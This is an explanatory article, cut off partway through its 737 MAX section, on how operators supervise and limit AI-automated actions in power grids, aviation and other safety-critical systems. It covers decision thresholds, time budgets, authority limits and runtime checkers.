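# Operator control and visibility over AI-automated actions in safety-critical systems

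## What operators supervise and why supervision fails

An operator interface is the set of displays, alarms and controls through which a trained person supervises a physical process or a vehicle. Airline pilots, reactor crews, train dispatchers and the engineers who run power grids all use one. Their systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Software has done part of the work for decades. Autopilots hold an aircraft's altitude, and protective relays disconnect a faulty power line faster than a person could. Newer software learns its behaviour from data, and some of it now recommends or carries out automated actions, which are changes to the controlled system that a machine selects, executes or both. A person usually remains answerable for the result, but can supervise only as well as the interface allows.

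### A power-grid control room

A transmission system operator is the company that runs a region's high-voltage network. Every line has a thermal limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and expands, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then flows over neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and in the worst case the cascade ends in a blackout. Operators therefore watch each line's loading ratio, which *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) writes as ρ; a line with ρ close to 1 is close to its limit. They also plan for accidents under the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element.

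When ρ climbs too high, operators can order power stations to change their output, restrict consumption or draw on batteries. They can also reroute power by switching inside a substation, where each line, generator and load connects to one of two busbars, heavy conductors that serve as junctions. Switching moves an element from one busbar to the other. It costs almost nothing, but there are many possible arrangements. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts up to 2^N for a substation with N elements, so ten elements can give 1,024 and two such substations together more than a million. According to *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, engineers today search these arrangements mostly by experience, testing candidates in a simulator.

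Suppose that on a windy afternoon an AI system in such a control room forecasts that one line will reach ρ = 1.08 at 15:00. It finds that moving two lines to the other busbar at a nearby substation would lower the ratio to 0.91. The AI might show this proposal to an operator, who examines it, decides and gives the switching order, or it might issue the order itself while the operator watches. In both cases, the decision must come before what Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the switching takes ten minutes to arrange, the operator has until 14:50, and a proposal that arrives at 14:55 is too late.

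The Dutch grid operator TenneT has installed an advisory tool called GridOptions, which recommends switching actions against congestion up to 24 hours ahead. A control-room operator first checks the hours in which lines will overload if nobody acts, then adds the tool's alternative strategies to the same table, compares them, and opens a drawing of the substation to see the exact switches. The tool offers several options, with evidence for and against each, because its developers didn't want to limit people to accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Operators make every decision and carry it out themselves, partly by telephone.

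Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Three of them gave it a usability score of 91.7 out of 100, but the researchers had picked two of those three because they did best in an earlier session. Trust, measured in all eight, was a more moderate 69.2. The study is good evidence that operators can use GridOptions. But the tool never gave poor advice in the sessions, so the study provides almost no evidence that operators would notice its mistakes.

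The nearest working example of a system that acts is Swiss, though it buys energy rather than switching lines. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment to hold the frequency at 50 hertz, and the national grid company, Swissgrid, activates reserve energy when they drift apart. Swissgrid (2026) describes an AI tool, the Optimizer, that chooses which reserve energy to activate and activates it without an operator's agreement. At first the tool only gave advice. Control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because consulting it took so long, and the company at one point brought in interns to raise the usage rate. The company responded by turning it into an autopilot between January and May 2025, and operators now review its results at intervals instead of approving its choices beforehand. This is the company's account of its own success, and it gives no figures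 on errors or interventions.

### Supervisory control and its four stages

Engineers call the Swiss arrangement supervisory control. A computer continuously measures and adjusts the process, while a person sets its goals, watches the result and steps in when something goes wrong. Systems of this kind vary widely, and a single overall level of automation describes them poorly because a system can do nearly all of one kind of work and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

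Three familiar devices carry out those stages in very different ways. An alarm filter sorts incoming alarms and holds back the minor ones. A route adviser helps a flight crew choose another airport when the weather worsens. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a prototype that accounts for fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. An automatic trip shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a fixed limit.

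| System | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter | Machine selects what to show | Machine ranks and groups alarms | Person | Person |
| Route adviser | Machine gathers flight and weather data | Machine compares airports | Machine proposes, person chooses | Person |
| Automatic trip | Machine | Machine, by one fixed rule | Machine | Machine |
| GridOptions | Machine, from data the operator selects | Machine calculates line loadings | Machine proposes several strategies, person chooses | Person |
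| Swissgrid's Optimizer | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, with later review by a person |

The trip is fully automatic in every column, and few engineers worry about it. Its rule is short and simple, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that only a reliable automatic response will do when a fault develops within seconds, as in some reactors. Power grids have long had automatic protection too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* notes that protection schemes already switch lines as a corrective measure.

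The alarm filter can cause harm even though it controls no equipment, because an operator cannot question an alarm that never appeared on the screen, and every later decision depends on what the filter let through. This matters for a tool such as aLLarMa, which ranks control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, has offered it to grid companies for testing. aLLarMa has no part in the action stage of the four-stage model, but it could still draw an operator's attention away from the most important alarm.

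Most AI in operational use at safety-critical sites in 2026 is advisory. In August, the company Atomic Canyon and several industry bodies launched NIVA, an assistant that searches regulations, technical reports and past incident records for staff at US nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the launch followed a six-month pilot, whose early adopters included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors. By October, suppliers had offered AI tools to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The same article stresses that NIVA and its main competitor stay well away from plant operations.

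That restraint is deliberate. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now", according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), which describes the company's earlier installation at Diablo Canyon in California. A troubleshooting assistant is nonetheless in development, and it would bring the software closer to decisions about how to handle faults. Grid switching tools are also only advisory so far, perhaps partly because of their interfaces. NESO, the British system operator, reviewed the existing products and found their interfaces too minimal to be much use in a control room.

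### How supervision fails

A competent operator supervises an AI that switches lines by itself, and for three hours the AI does well. Supervision can still fail in fairly predictable ways, and very few of these failures come from carelessness.

The operator may lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who control a process by hand gain much of this awareness by doing the work. Bainbridge pointed out that they carry a set of predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, rather than a list of readings, and that this takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who takes over from automation in a hurry doesn't have that time. In the grid room, the AI may have rearranged four substations since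 lunch. When it hands back the fifth problem, the diagram on the screen is correct, but the operator is still thinking about the network as it was that morning.

Operators also struggle to sustain attention. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The old remedy was to make operators write readings in a log, but it failed because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Grid control rooms are rarely quiet, but the finding still applies to the particular task the AI has taken over, because an operator with a dozen other demands has good reason to stop looking at the one screen that has shown no problems for months.

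Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, despite other available evidence. An operator might approve a switching proposal even though a colleague mentioned an hour earlier that a breaker at that substation was sticking, or overlook a rising load because no alarm has sounded. Mussi and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid emergency in which someone trusts the AI's recommendations and neglects a manual step that would have relieved a congested line, which lets the failure spread. The bias is hard to correct because relying on good advice is sensible. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks every proposal will find no error 99 times and may well conclude that checking is a waste of effort.

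Bainbridge's paper is the classic explanation of why these problems come with the design. It is five pages long and mostly argument, with few measurements of its own. She observed that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rare, difficult tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators also lose the practice that would have prepared them for those tasks. Manual skill decays without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect and set the process swinging. Takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than usual. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may therefore need the largest investment in operator training.

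A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to monitor whether it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this task impossible because the operator can judge at most whether a decision looks acceptable. Her objection applies only partly to the grid example. Nobody could verify that a proposal is the best of a million arrangements, but an operator can run it through a simulator to see whether the overload disappears. This check takes time, however, and Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

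Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the controller can compensate no further. An AI that repeatedly relieves the same corridor by switching could have this effect. Every line would stay below its limit, but each switching action would leave fewer available. The operator would then face the problem at its worst, with no trend on the display to explain it.

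These supervision failures do not show that operators are the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, treats the variability of human behaviour as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual human-factors remedies would work. Bainbridge had similarly observed that no procedure covers every event, so companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

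### What learned systems add

Bainbridge wrote about automation that engineers had programmed step by step. Given stable inputs, it does exactly what its code specifies, and a specialist can explain why. Models that learn from data are less predictable and harder to explain. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of classroom training would let pilots follow such a system's reasoning unless designers add a separate layer of explanation.

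One consequence is that a learned model can be wrong while every component works. When a sensor breaks, its reading often freezes or drops to zero, and a warning lights up. But a model's bad switching proposal arrives in the same format as its good ones, perhaps with a high confidence figure. The model may therefore violate Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously.

An AI system's competence is also uneven in ways that do not match a person's sense of what is hard. The EUROCONTROL paper lists biased data and errors at the edges of a model's training data among the known weaknesses of current AI. A grid model might handle a storm well because its training simulations included many storms, then misjudge a mild public holiday with low demand and one substation in an unusual maintenance state. An operator who watched it handle the storm would reasonably expect the holiday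 to be easy, since that inference usually works with a human colleague.

Software updates can make an operator's knowledge of a system out of date. Operators learn by experience where a system is strong and where it needs watching, and Mussi and colleagues regard this understanding as essential to working with it. The assistant they propose would itself keep learning from operators' feedback, and Swissgrid says it continually improves the Optimizer. Each change may well make the software better on average, but it may also move the weak spots, so that operators no longer know when to be suspicious. Aviation offers a loose precedent. After electronic displays replaced dials in cockpits, there was a spate of accidents involving the new automation before crews and designers adapted.

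### Two bodies of design guidance

Designers who want to prevent these failures can draw on two traditions. The first is human-factors engineering, which developed around aviation and nuclear power. Its practitioners study trained professionals and past accidents, and their work leads to requirements that a regulator can enforce, such as the European rules for cockpit design and the US guidance for reviewing nuclear control rooms. Its extension to AI is recent. The EUROCONTROL paper sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, which had been applied to three prototypes by 2025. The second tradition is usability work on consumer and office software, which produced the widely used guidelines for human-AI interaction that Microsoft researchers published in 2019. Its practitioners have far more experience with AI products in daily use, but the field developed around users who can usually notice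 a mistake and easily undo it. A grid operator can order a switch back to its old position, but some equipment must cool down before it can switch again, and by then the overloaded line may have disconnected.

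## Deciding which actions the AI may take on its own

Designers have to define the AI's scope, meaning which actions it may take and under what conditions, before they design any screens. A single permission for "grid switching" would be too coarse, because it would cover both a routine change on a quiet night and a switch that leaves a hospital with only one power line.

### Listing and judging the actions

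The work starts with a list. Each entry names an action, the equipment it affects and the circumstances, because the same command can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Actions that move no equipment belong on the list too, since an alarm filter can mislead an operator without touching the grid. The design team then estimates, for each entry, what a wrong action would cost, what inaction would cost, whether anyone could undo the action, and how much time there is. For the grid control room, part of the list might look like this:

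| Action | If the action is wrong | If nobody acts | Can someone undo it? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an extra simulation | Wasted computing time | Operators may overlook an option | Nothing to undo | Hours |
| Move two lines to another busbar before a forecast overload | Another line may overload | The first line may disconnect | Yes, though some equipment must cool first | Minutes to hours |
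| Open a breaker for planned maintenance | Customers lose power, or a worker suffers an injury | The work slips by a day | The switch, but not the injury | Days |
| Disconnect a line with a short circuit | The grid loses a healthy line | Fire and ruined equipment | Usually | A fraction of a second |

The last two rows involve much the same hardware, and a mistake in either could be serious. They differ in what happens if nobody acts, which is why automatic relays have handled short circuits for decades, while few engineers would let software open a maintenance breaker by itself.

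Reversibility is easy to overrate because a mistake can be reversed in practice only if somebody notices it in time. Suppose a wrong switch causes 100 units of harm when an operator catches it and 10,000 when nobody does, and that operators catch nine in ten. The average harm from a wrong switch is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 units. A better undo button could prevent at most 90 of those units, because the other 1,000 come from mistakes that nobody caught.

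### A threshold for acting

A list of consequences doesn't settle how sure the AI must be before it acts. The usual answer comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then decided whether to open the calendar.

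Horvitz considered four outcomes. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. Weighting the utilities by the probability p that the user wants the service gives an expected value for acting and another for doing nothing, and the program should choose the option with the higher value. The threshold is the probability at which the two values are equal.

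In a control room, p becomes the probability that an action is right for the present state of the plant. The four utilities reduce to two costs. C_wrong is the loss from taking a wrong action, compared with leaving things alone. C_missed is the loss from leaving things alone when the action was right. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is the cheaper choice when

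p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

Three invented cases show how far the threshold can move.

| Case | C_wrong | C_missed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar entry | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Open a breaker when nothing is urgent | 10,000 | 10 | 0.999 |
| Avoid an imminent collision | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.09 |

An unwanted calendar entry is a small annoyance and a missed meeting a slightly larger one, so the program may act on a fairly weak guess. With the breaker, an AI that is 99 percent sure faces an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 if it acts and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 if it waits, so it should be much surer before acting. In the collision case, an AI that is only 20 percent sure faces an expected loss of 8,000 if it acts and 20,000 if it doesn't, so it should act even though the alarm is probably false.

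High stakes alone therefore don't determine whether the AI should act on its own. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C_wrong to C_missed, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it. A rule such as "the AI must never act alone where lives are at risk" accounts for C_wrong but not C_missed.

The costs will be the hardest part to agree on, particularly when the ratio compares money with an injury. Rough figures can be enough, though. If a delayed breaker operation cost 100 units instead of 10, the threshold would fall only from 0.999 to 0.990, so a team whose members disagreed tenfold about the cost of delay would probably still keep the decision with a person.

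### Ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft are a real example of the third case. A pilot in a hard turn can black out or lose track of which way is up, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

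The collision avoidance system acts without asking the pilot first, because the pilot may be unable to respond. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a student's aircraft falling from 17,000 feet, which would have hit the ground in about 15 seconds. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet. Earlier systems only gave warnings, and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why these proved insufficient. False alarms reduced pilots' trust, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a conscious one might misread the warning or fly the wrong escape.

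Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, though the count is undated. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, the island's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster installation, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). It is unclear whether the system would have prevented that crash. Both sides received new flight software for testing in July.

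The case supports automatic action, but it also exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats each decision in isolation and so leaves out the harm that a false activation does to every later decision. At a threshold of 0.09, the formula would allow ten needless pull-ups for each one that saved an aircraft. Fighter pilots would not accept that many, and they can switch the system off.

The developers' first aim was for the system to do no harm, their second was for it not to impede the pilot, and avoiding collisions came third. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that doing no harm partly means the recovery manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, overstress the airframe or make the aircraft uncontrollable.

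The engineers reconciled these aims by making the system wait. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The engineers used the results to determine how late a recovery must begin for pilots not to regard it as a nuisance. A short interval, which Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance budget", separates that moment from the last one at which a maximum-effort recovery would still clear the ground. Auto GCAS acts within this interval. By then almost any pilot who was able to pull up would have done so, so the intervention is far more likely to be needed. Waiting does almost no harm until the interval closes, and p rises in the meantime.

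In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. These pilots had tested it closely, so ordinary squadron pilots may see it differently. The researchers also worried that pilots could use the display to fly nearer the ground than before, because two arrows on it close in on each other as a recovery approaches. If people take more risks because a safeguard exists, the cost estimates that justified it no longer hold.

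Small civilian aircraft would be a harder case, since their autopilots manoeuvre much more gently. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a contractor's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, proposed a way to judge whether such a system does more good than harm. Their risk ratio divides the risk of collision with the system installed by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it could never have prevented, collisions it acts on but fails to prevent, and collisions it causes. If 100 crashes would happen without the system, and with it there are 10 it could not have prevented, 5 it failed to prevent and 2 it caused, the ratio is 0.17. A ratio above 1 means the system makes flying more dangerous.

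Besides a low ratio, they want the system to do better than an average pilot would in the time remaining. They also hold it to a stricter standard for causing danger than for failing to remove it. Adapting figures from existing rules on mid-air collision avoidance, they would accept a one in 1,000 probability per flight hour of failing to clear terrain. The limit for a false activation that creates a risk of collision is one in 10,000 near airports and one in 100,000 in cruise.

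Even if a death counts the same whichever way it comes about, there is a practical reason for the asymmetry. A failed rescue matters only when an aircraft is about to crash, which is rare, whereas a false activation can happen in any hour of flying. Official guidance puts fatal accidents in poor visibility at about one per 10,000 hours for light single-engine aircraft. A device that caused one crash per 10,000 hours would match that rate on its own.

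### Asking as a third choice

Horvitz's program can do nothing, ask the user, or act. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking delays an action the user does want. The program therefore needs two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The two thresholds are easy to calculate if asking always carries the same penalty, C_ask, and the person always answers correctly. Asking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds C_ask / C_missed, and better than acting until p reaches 1 − C_ask / C_wrong. If the penalty for a question about the calendar is 0.2, the program should ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.8. For the non-urgent breaker, where the penalty for asking is 1, the range is 0.1 to 0.9999, so the AI should ask in nearly every case where operating the breaker is worth considering.

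For the falling aircraft, asking the operator is never useful because the answer would arrive after the crash. The calculation is also wrong if the operator's answers are unreliable, since an operator who approves proposals out of habit delays the action without checking it.

LookOut could also do part of a task. When it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. The same approach would suit control rooms, where a grid AI could prepare a switching sequence and simulate its effects, then leave the operator to give the order. Carrying out the wrong sequence might black out a town, while preparing it wastes some effort.

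### When the confidence figure is wrong

All these thresholds depend on p being well calibrated. For example, a well-calibrated model is right in 95 percent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.95. Learned models are often poorly calibrated, particularly in situations unlike their training data.

Suppose the AI reports 0.99995 confidence in the breaker operation but is right only 98 percent of the time when it reports that figure. Because its reported confidence exceeds the upper threshold of 0.9999, it acts without asking, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. Waiting would have had an expected loss of about 10, so an error of less than two percentage points made the expected loss about twenty times larger. An error of that size would rarely matter in the collision case, where the AI needs to be only 9 percent sure.

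Testing cannot easily establish that an AI is reliable in rare situations. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. A grid company might collect that many ordinary switching operations, but it will never collect 3,000 public holidays with one substation in an unusual maintenance state. Pooling the holidays with the ordinary days would produce a reassuring average, but it would be little evidence of how the AI performs on the holidays.

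Simulation helps in testing autonomous systems. LeClair and colleagues consider large numbers of randomised simulations necessary even for ground-collision avoidance, whose rules are fixed and fully understandable, but they still describe failure rates for autonomous systems as difficult to establish. A learned model is harder to test than a system with fixed rules, and simulation can test it only on the range of cases the simulator can produce.

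When the required threshold is very high, the AI's own confidence figure is a poor reason to let it act alone. The company can keep a person in the decision or have a separate, simpler check confirm the action. It can also make the action less dangerous, for instance with an authority limit, which restricts how far, how fast or how often one automated action can change the system. This lowers C_wrong and therefore the threshold.

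### The time budget

Keeping a person in the decision works only if the person has time to make it. Suppose a pressure starts to rise in a chemical plant and will burst a vessel in 60 seconds. The following times are illustrative:

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices | 10 | 10 |
| The operator understands what is happening | 25 | 35 |
| The operator decides what to do | 15 | 50 |
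| The operator acts | 5 | 55 |
| The process responds | 20 | 75 |

The pressure comes down 15 seconds after the vessel bursts. The operator in this example is neither slow nor careless, and extra vigilance would not bring the pressure down in time. A safety case is wrong if it lists "operator intervention" as the protection against this hazard.

Mussi and colleagues use a "last time to decide" for power grids, and counting back from the deadline this way leads to the same conclusion. Acting and waiting for the process to respond take 25 seconds together, so the operator must decide by second 35, but has only just understood the problem by then.

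A clearer display might cut the time an operator needs to understand the problem from 25 seconds to 10, but that brings the total to exactly 60 seconds and leaves no margin. Operators also vary, and one who is on the phone about another fault may take a minute just to notice. The company should therefore time its own operators in a simulator, under their normal workload, and plan for the slow responses instead of the average.

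If operators still wouldn't have enough time to intervene, the remaining options lie outside the interface. Engineers can detect the hazard earlier, slow the process down or install automatic protection that doesn't depend on the AI. They can also let the AI act, provided that it meets the threshold without relying on a person to catch its mistakes. An override button may still be worth having for times when an operator is already watching, but it doesn't change the calculation.

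People can make some decisions only if they make them in advance. No operator could approve the emergency release of pressure within 60 seconds, but engineers and operators can agree months beforehand on the conditions that will trigger it. Pilots do roughly this when they fly with Auto GCAS switched on.

### What wider automation does to the operator

Even if each permission passes these tests separately, all of them together could leave the operator worse off. An AI that handles twenty kinds of switching leaves a person with less practice and a vaguer picture of the network than one that handles two. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much work a machine takes over. The degree rises when the machine does more of one kind of work, or when it goes from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

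Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. As automation increased, performance in routine conditions improved (rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but performance after the automation failed got worse (−0.34), and so did situation awareness (−0.29). Workload appeared to fall, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The declines in performance and awareness seemed most likely when automation went beyond helping people analyse information and began to select actions.

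Some of the researchers compare this to felling trees, because taller trees fall further. However, the correlations are moderate, and results varied between experiments, with some showing no harm. About half of the experiments measured how people recovered when the automation stopped completely and they took over by hand. An AI that keeps running but makes a bad switching decision presents a different problem, because the operator must first realise that something has gone wrong.

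Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such findings could predict performance in a complex workplace. Responding to David Kaber, a researcher who had raised concerns about the inconsistent experiments, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and that their behaviour emerges from many interactions. They preferred to study realistic work and derive design principles from what they observed. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off and argued that adjusting the model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

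Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the trade-off in realistic plant simulations and reported in 2020 that they had not found it. Defenders of the model replied that the study was not a proper test of what happens when automation fails.

Neither side has settled the question for an AI in a control room. The laboratory experiments compare conditions cleanly, but many use tasks much simpler than running a plant. Realistic simulations are closer to the job, but they usually involve few crews and can easily miss a moderate effect. A company can't assume that operators will recover badly when a highly automated system fails, and it certainly can't assume that they will recover well. It has to make the automation fail in a simulator and observe how they respond. The boundary between analysis and action selection is a sensible place to start, since an AI that selects actions changes the operator's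 job even if a person still gives every order.

### Choosing among bounded routines

AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has proposed a different way to divide work between people and AI. In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) start from the view that people normally can't supervise a large autonomous AI. They doubt that explanations will fix this, because a person who receives an explanation still has the passive job of accepting or rejecting the AI's decision.

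They would replace the single large AI with many "primitives" (a term from Wahde and Virgolin), autonomous routines that are each narrow enough for a person to understand. The operator chooses which ones to use, sets priorities among them and decides the overall strategy. Mussi and colleagues similarly describe the operator as a "director" who gives instructions to AI agents.

To find suitable primitives, the researchers interview and observe operators, then break the job down into goals, tasks and subtasks. They rate each subtask on three criteria, starting with the smallest. The subtask's purpose must be clear from its name and context. A person must be able to follow how it gets from inputs to result, though not necessarily the mathematics inside. And it must be a complete unit of work that has no hidden side effects and combines easily with others. If a subtask scores badly, they try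 the larger task that contains it.

In their railway example, "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it hides several actions and trade-offs behind one label. A better primitive would identify the trains that a disruption affects at a given place during a given period. A dispatcher can name its inputs and check its rule, which is to include any train whose planned route crosses that section of track in that period. The dispatcher would then decide which of those trains get priority.

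The proposal is attractive because it gives operators work to do before things go wrong, and doing that work maintains their understanding of the system. But Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested it. Two routines that are each easy to understand may also interact unexpectedly. For example, one might relieve a power line by shifting current onto a line that the other is meant to protect. Some of AI's value in grid switching also comes from searching combinations across many substations at once, which narrow routines might miss.

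The three criteria also assess whether people can understand a routine, not how much damage it can do. A primitive that opens one named breaker would probably score well on all three. In the non-urgent case above, where asking a question carries a penalty of 1, the AI would still need a probability of 0.9999 before running that primitive without asking.

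## Limiting what each automated action can do

An authority limit reduces the damage a wrong action can do, so the AI needs less certainty before acting. Every limit also has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the benefit that led the company to install the AI.

### Seven kinds of limit

Suppose the grid company lets its AI switch lines without asking for approval. The company might limit it to two lines per action, so that a mistake disturbs only a small part of the network. However, some overloads can be fixed only by switching five lines together. The AI would have to leave those overloads alone or switch the lines in steps, and the network can be in a worse state partway through than it was at the start.

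A rate limit, such as one action every ten minutes, gives operators time to notice one mistake before the AI can make another. It also slows the AI down in an emergency, when the grid may need several correct actions in quick succession.

A limit on repetition makes the AI stop after, say, four actions in a shift, so it can't keep responding to the same false reading. But on a stormy afternoon the AI may reach the limit by two o'clock, just when the operators want its help. The designers must also decide what resets the count, because a careless choice can make the limit useless.

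The AI can be confined to permitted operating conditions, the situations for which engineers designed and tested it. The grid company might exclude days when a substation is in an unusual maintenance state. However, this leaves the hard cases to an operator who may be out of practice. The restriction also protects only against conditions that somebody thought to list and that the system can detect.

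A system can guard against a broken instrument by letting the AI act only when two independent sensors measuring the same quantity agree within a margin. With only two sensors, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system usually stops. Narrowing the margin catches more bad readings but also causes more needless stops.

An interlock blocks an action while some condition holds. For example, a breaker cannot close while a maintenance crew has earthed the line. A hardware interlock is very hard for software to bypass, but it is also very hard for an operator to bypass in the rare emergency when breaking the rule would be right.

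Finally, a permission can have a time limit. An operator who approves a switching plan at 13:00 does so based on the state of the network at that time, and that judgement may no longer hold by 17:00. Shorter time limits mean more requests for the operator, and a permission should not expire partway through a switching sequence.

### Enforcing limits outside the AI

Training a model to respect a limit makes violations less likely, but the model may still violate the limit on unfamiliar inputs, and the next update may change its behaviour. Short, ordinary code that compares a command with a numerical limit is much easier to test thoroughly. Runtime assurance therefore puts a simple checker between the AI and the equipment. The checker can pass a command, reject it, reduce it, or switch to a simpler controller with a proven record. It must switch early enough for that controller to restore safe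 operation.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out such a design for laboratories in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. The design guards against commands that are valid code but would, for instance, overheat a reaction. It describes the safe region with a function h, which is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. A filter then finds the command closest to the AI's that keeps h from falling too fast.

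Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C. Then h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature. If the AI's command u is the heating rate in degrees per minute, and heat losses are negligible, the filter's rule becomes

u ≤ γ × (80 − T)

where γ sets how cautiously the reactor approaches the limit. With γ = 0.5 per minute, the filter allows heating at up to 10 degrees per minute at 60 °C, 1 degree per minute at 78 °C and none at 80 °C. If the AI asks for 4 degrees per minute throughout, nothing changes until the reactor reaches 72 °C. From then on the filter reduces the command a little more with each degree.

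A filter that checks an AI's actions using the same sensor as the AI is subject to the same sensor errors. The proof that the reactor stays below 80 °C assumes that the thermometer is right. If the thermometer reads 10 degrees low, the filter will let the reactor reach 90 °C.

*Safe-SDL* adds a protocol for each physical operation. The system records the request, locks the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms the outcome. A failure at any stage aborts the operation. The protocol borrows from database transactions, which can be undone if they fail. Software can't undo a physical step such as mixing two chemicals, so the stages before execution matter most. The paper supports the framework with theory and an analysis of existing laboratory software, which are weaker evidence than an operating record.

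### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and further forward. Near a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this. When the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

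MCAS followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but few automated actions have been investigated as thoroughly. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, describes how weak or missing limits combined in the first crash, that of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018.

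Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more movement at low speed, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This meant that two uncorrected activations could use up the whole range, compared with seven under the old limit.

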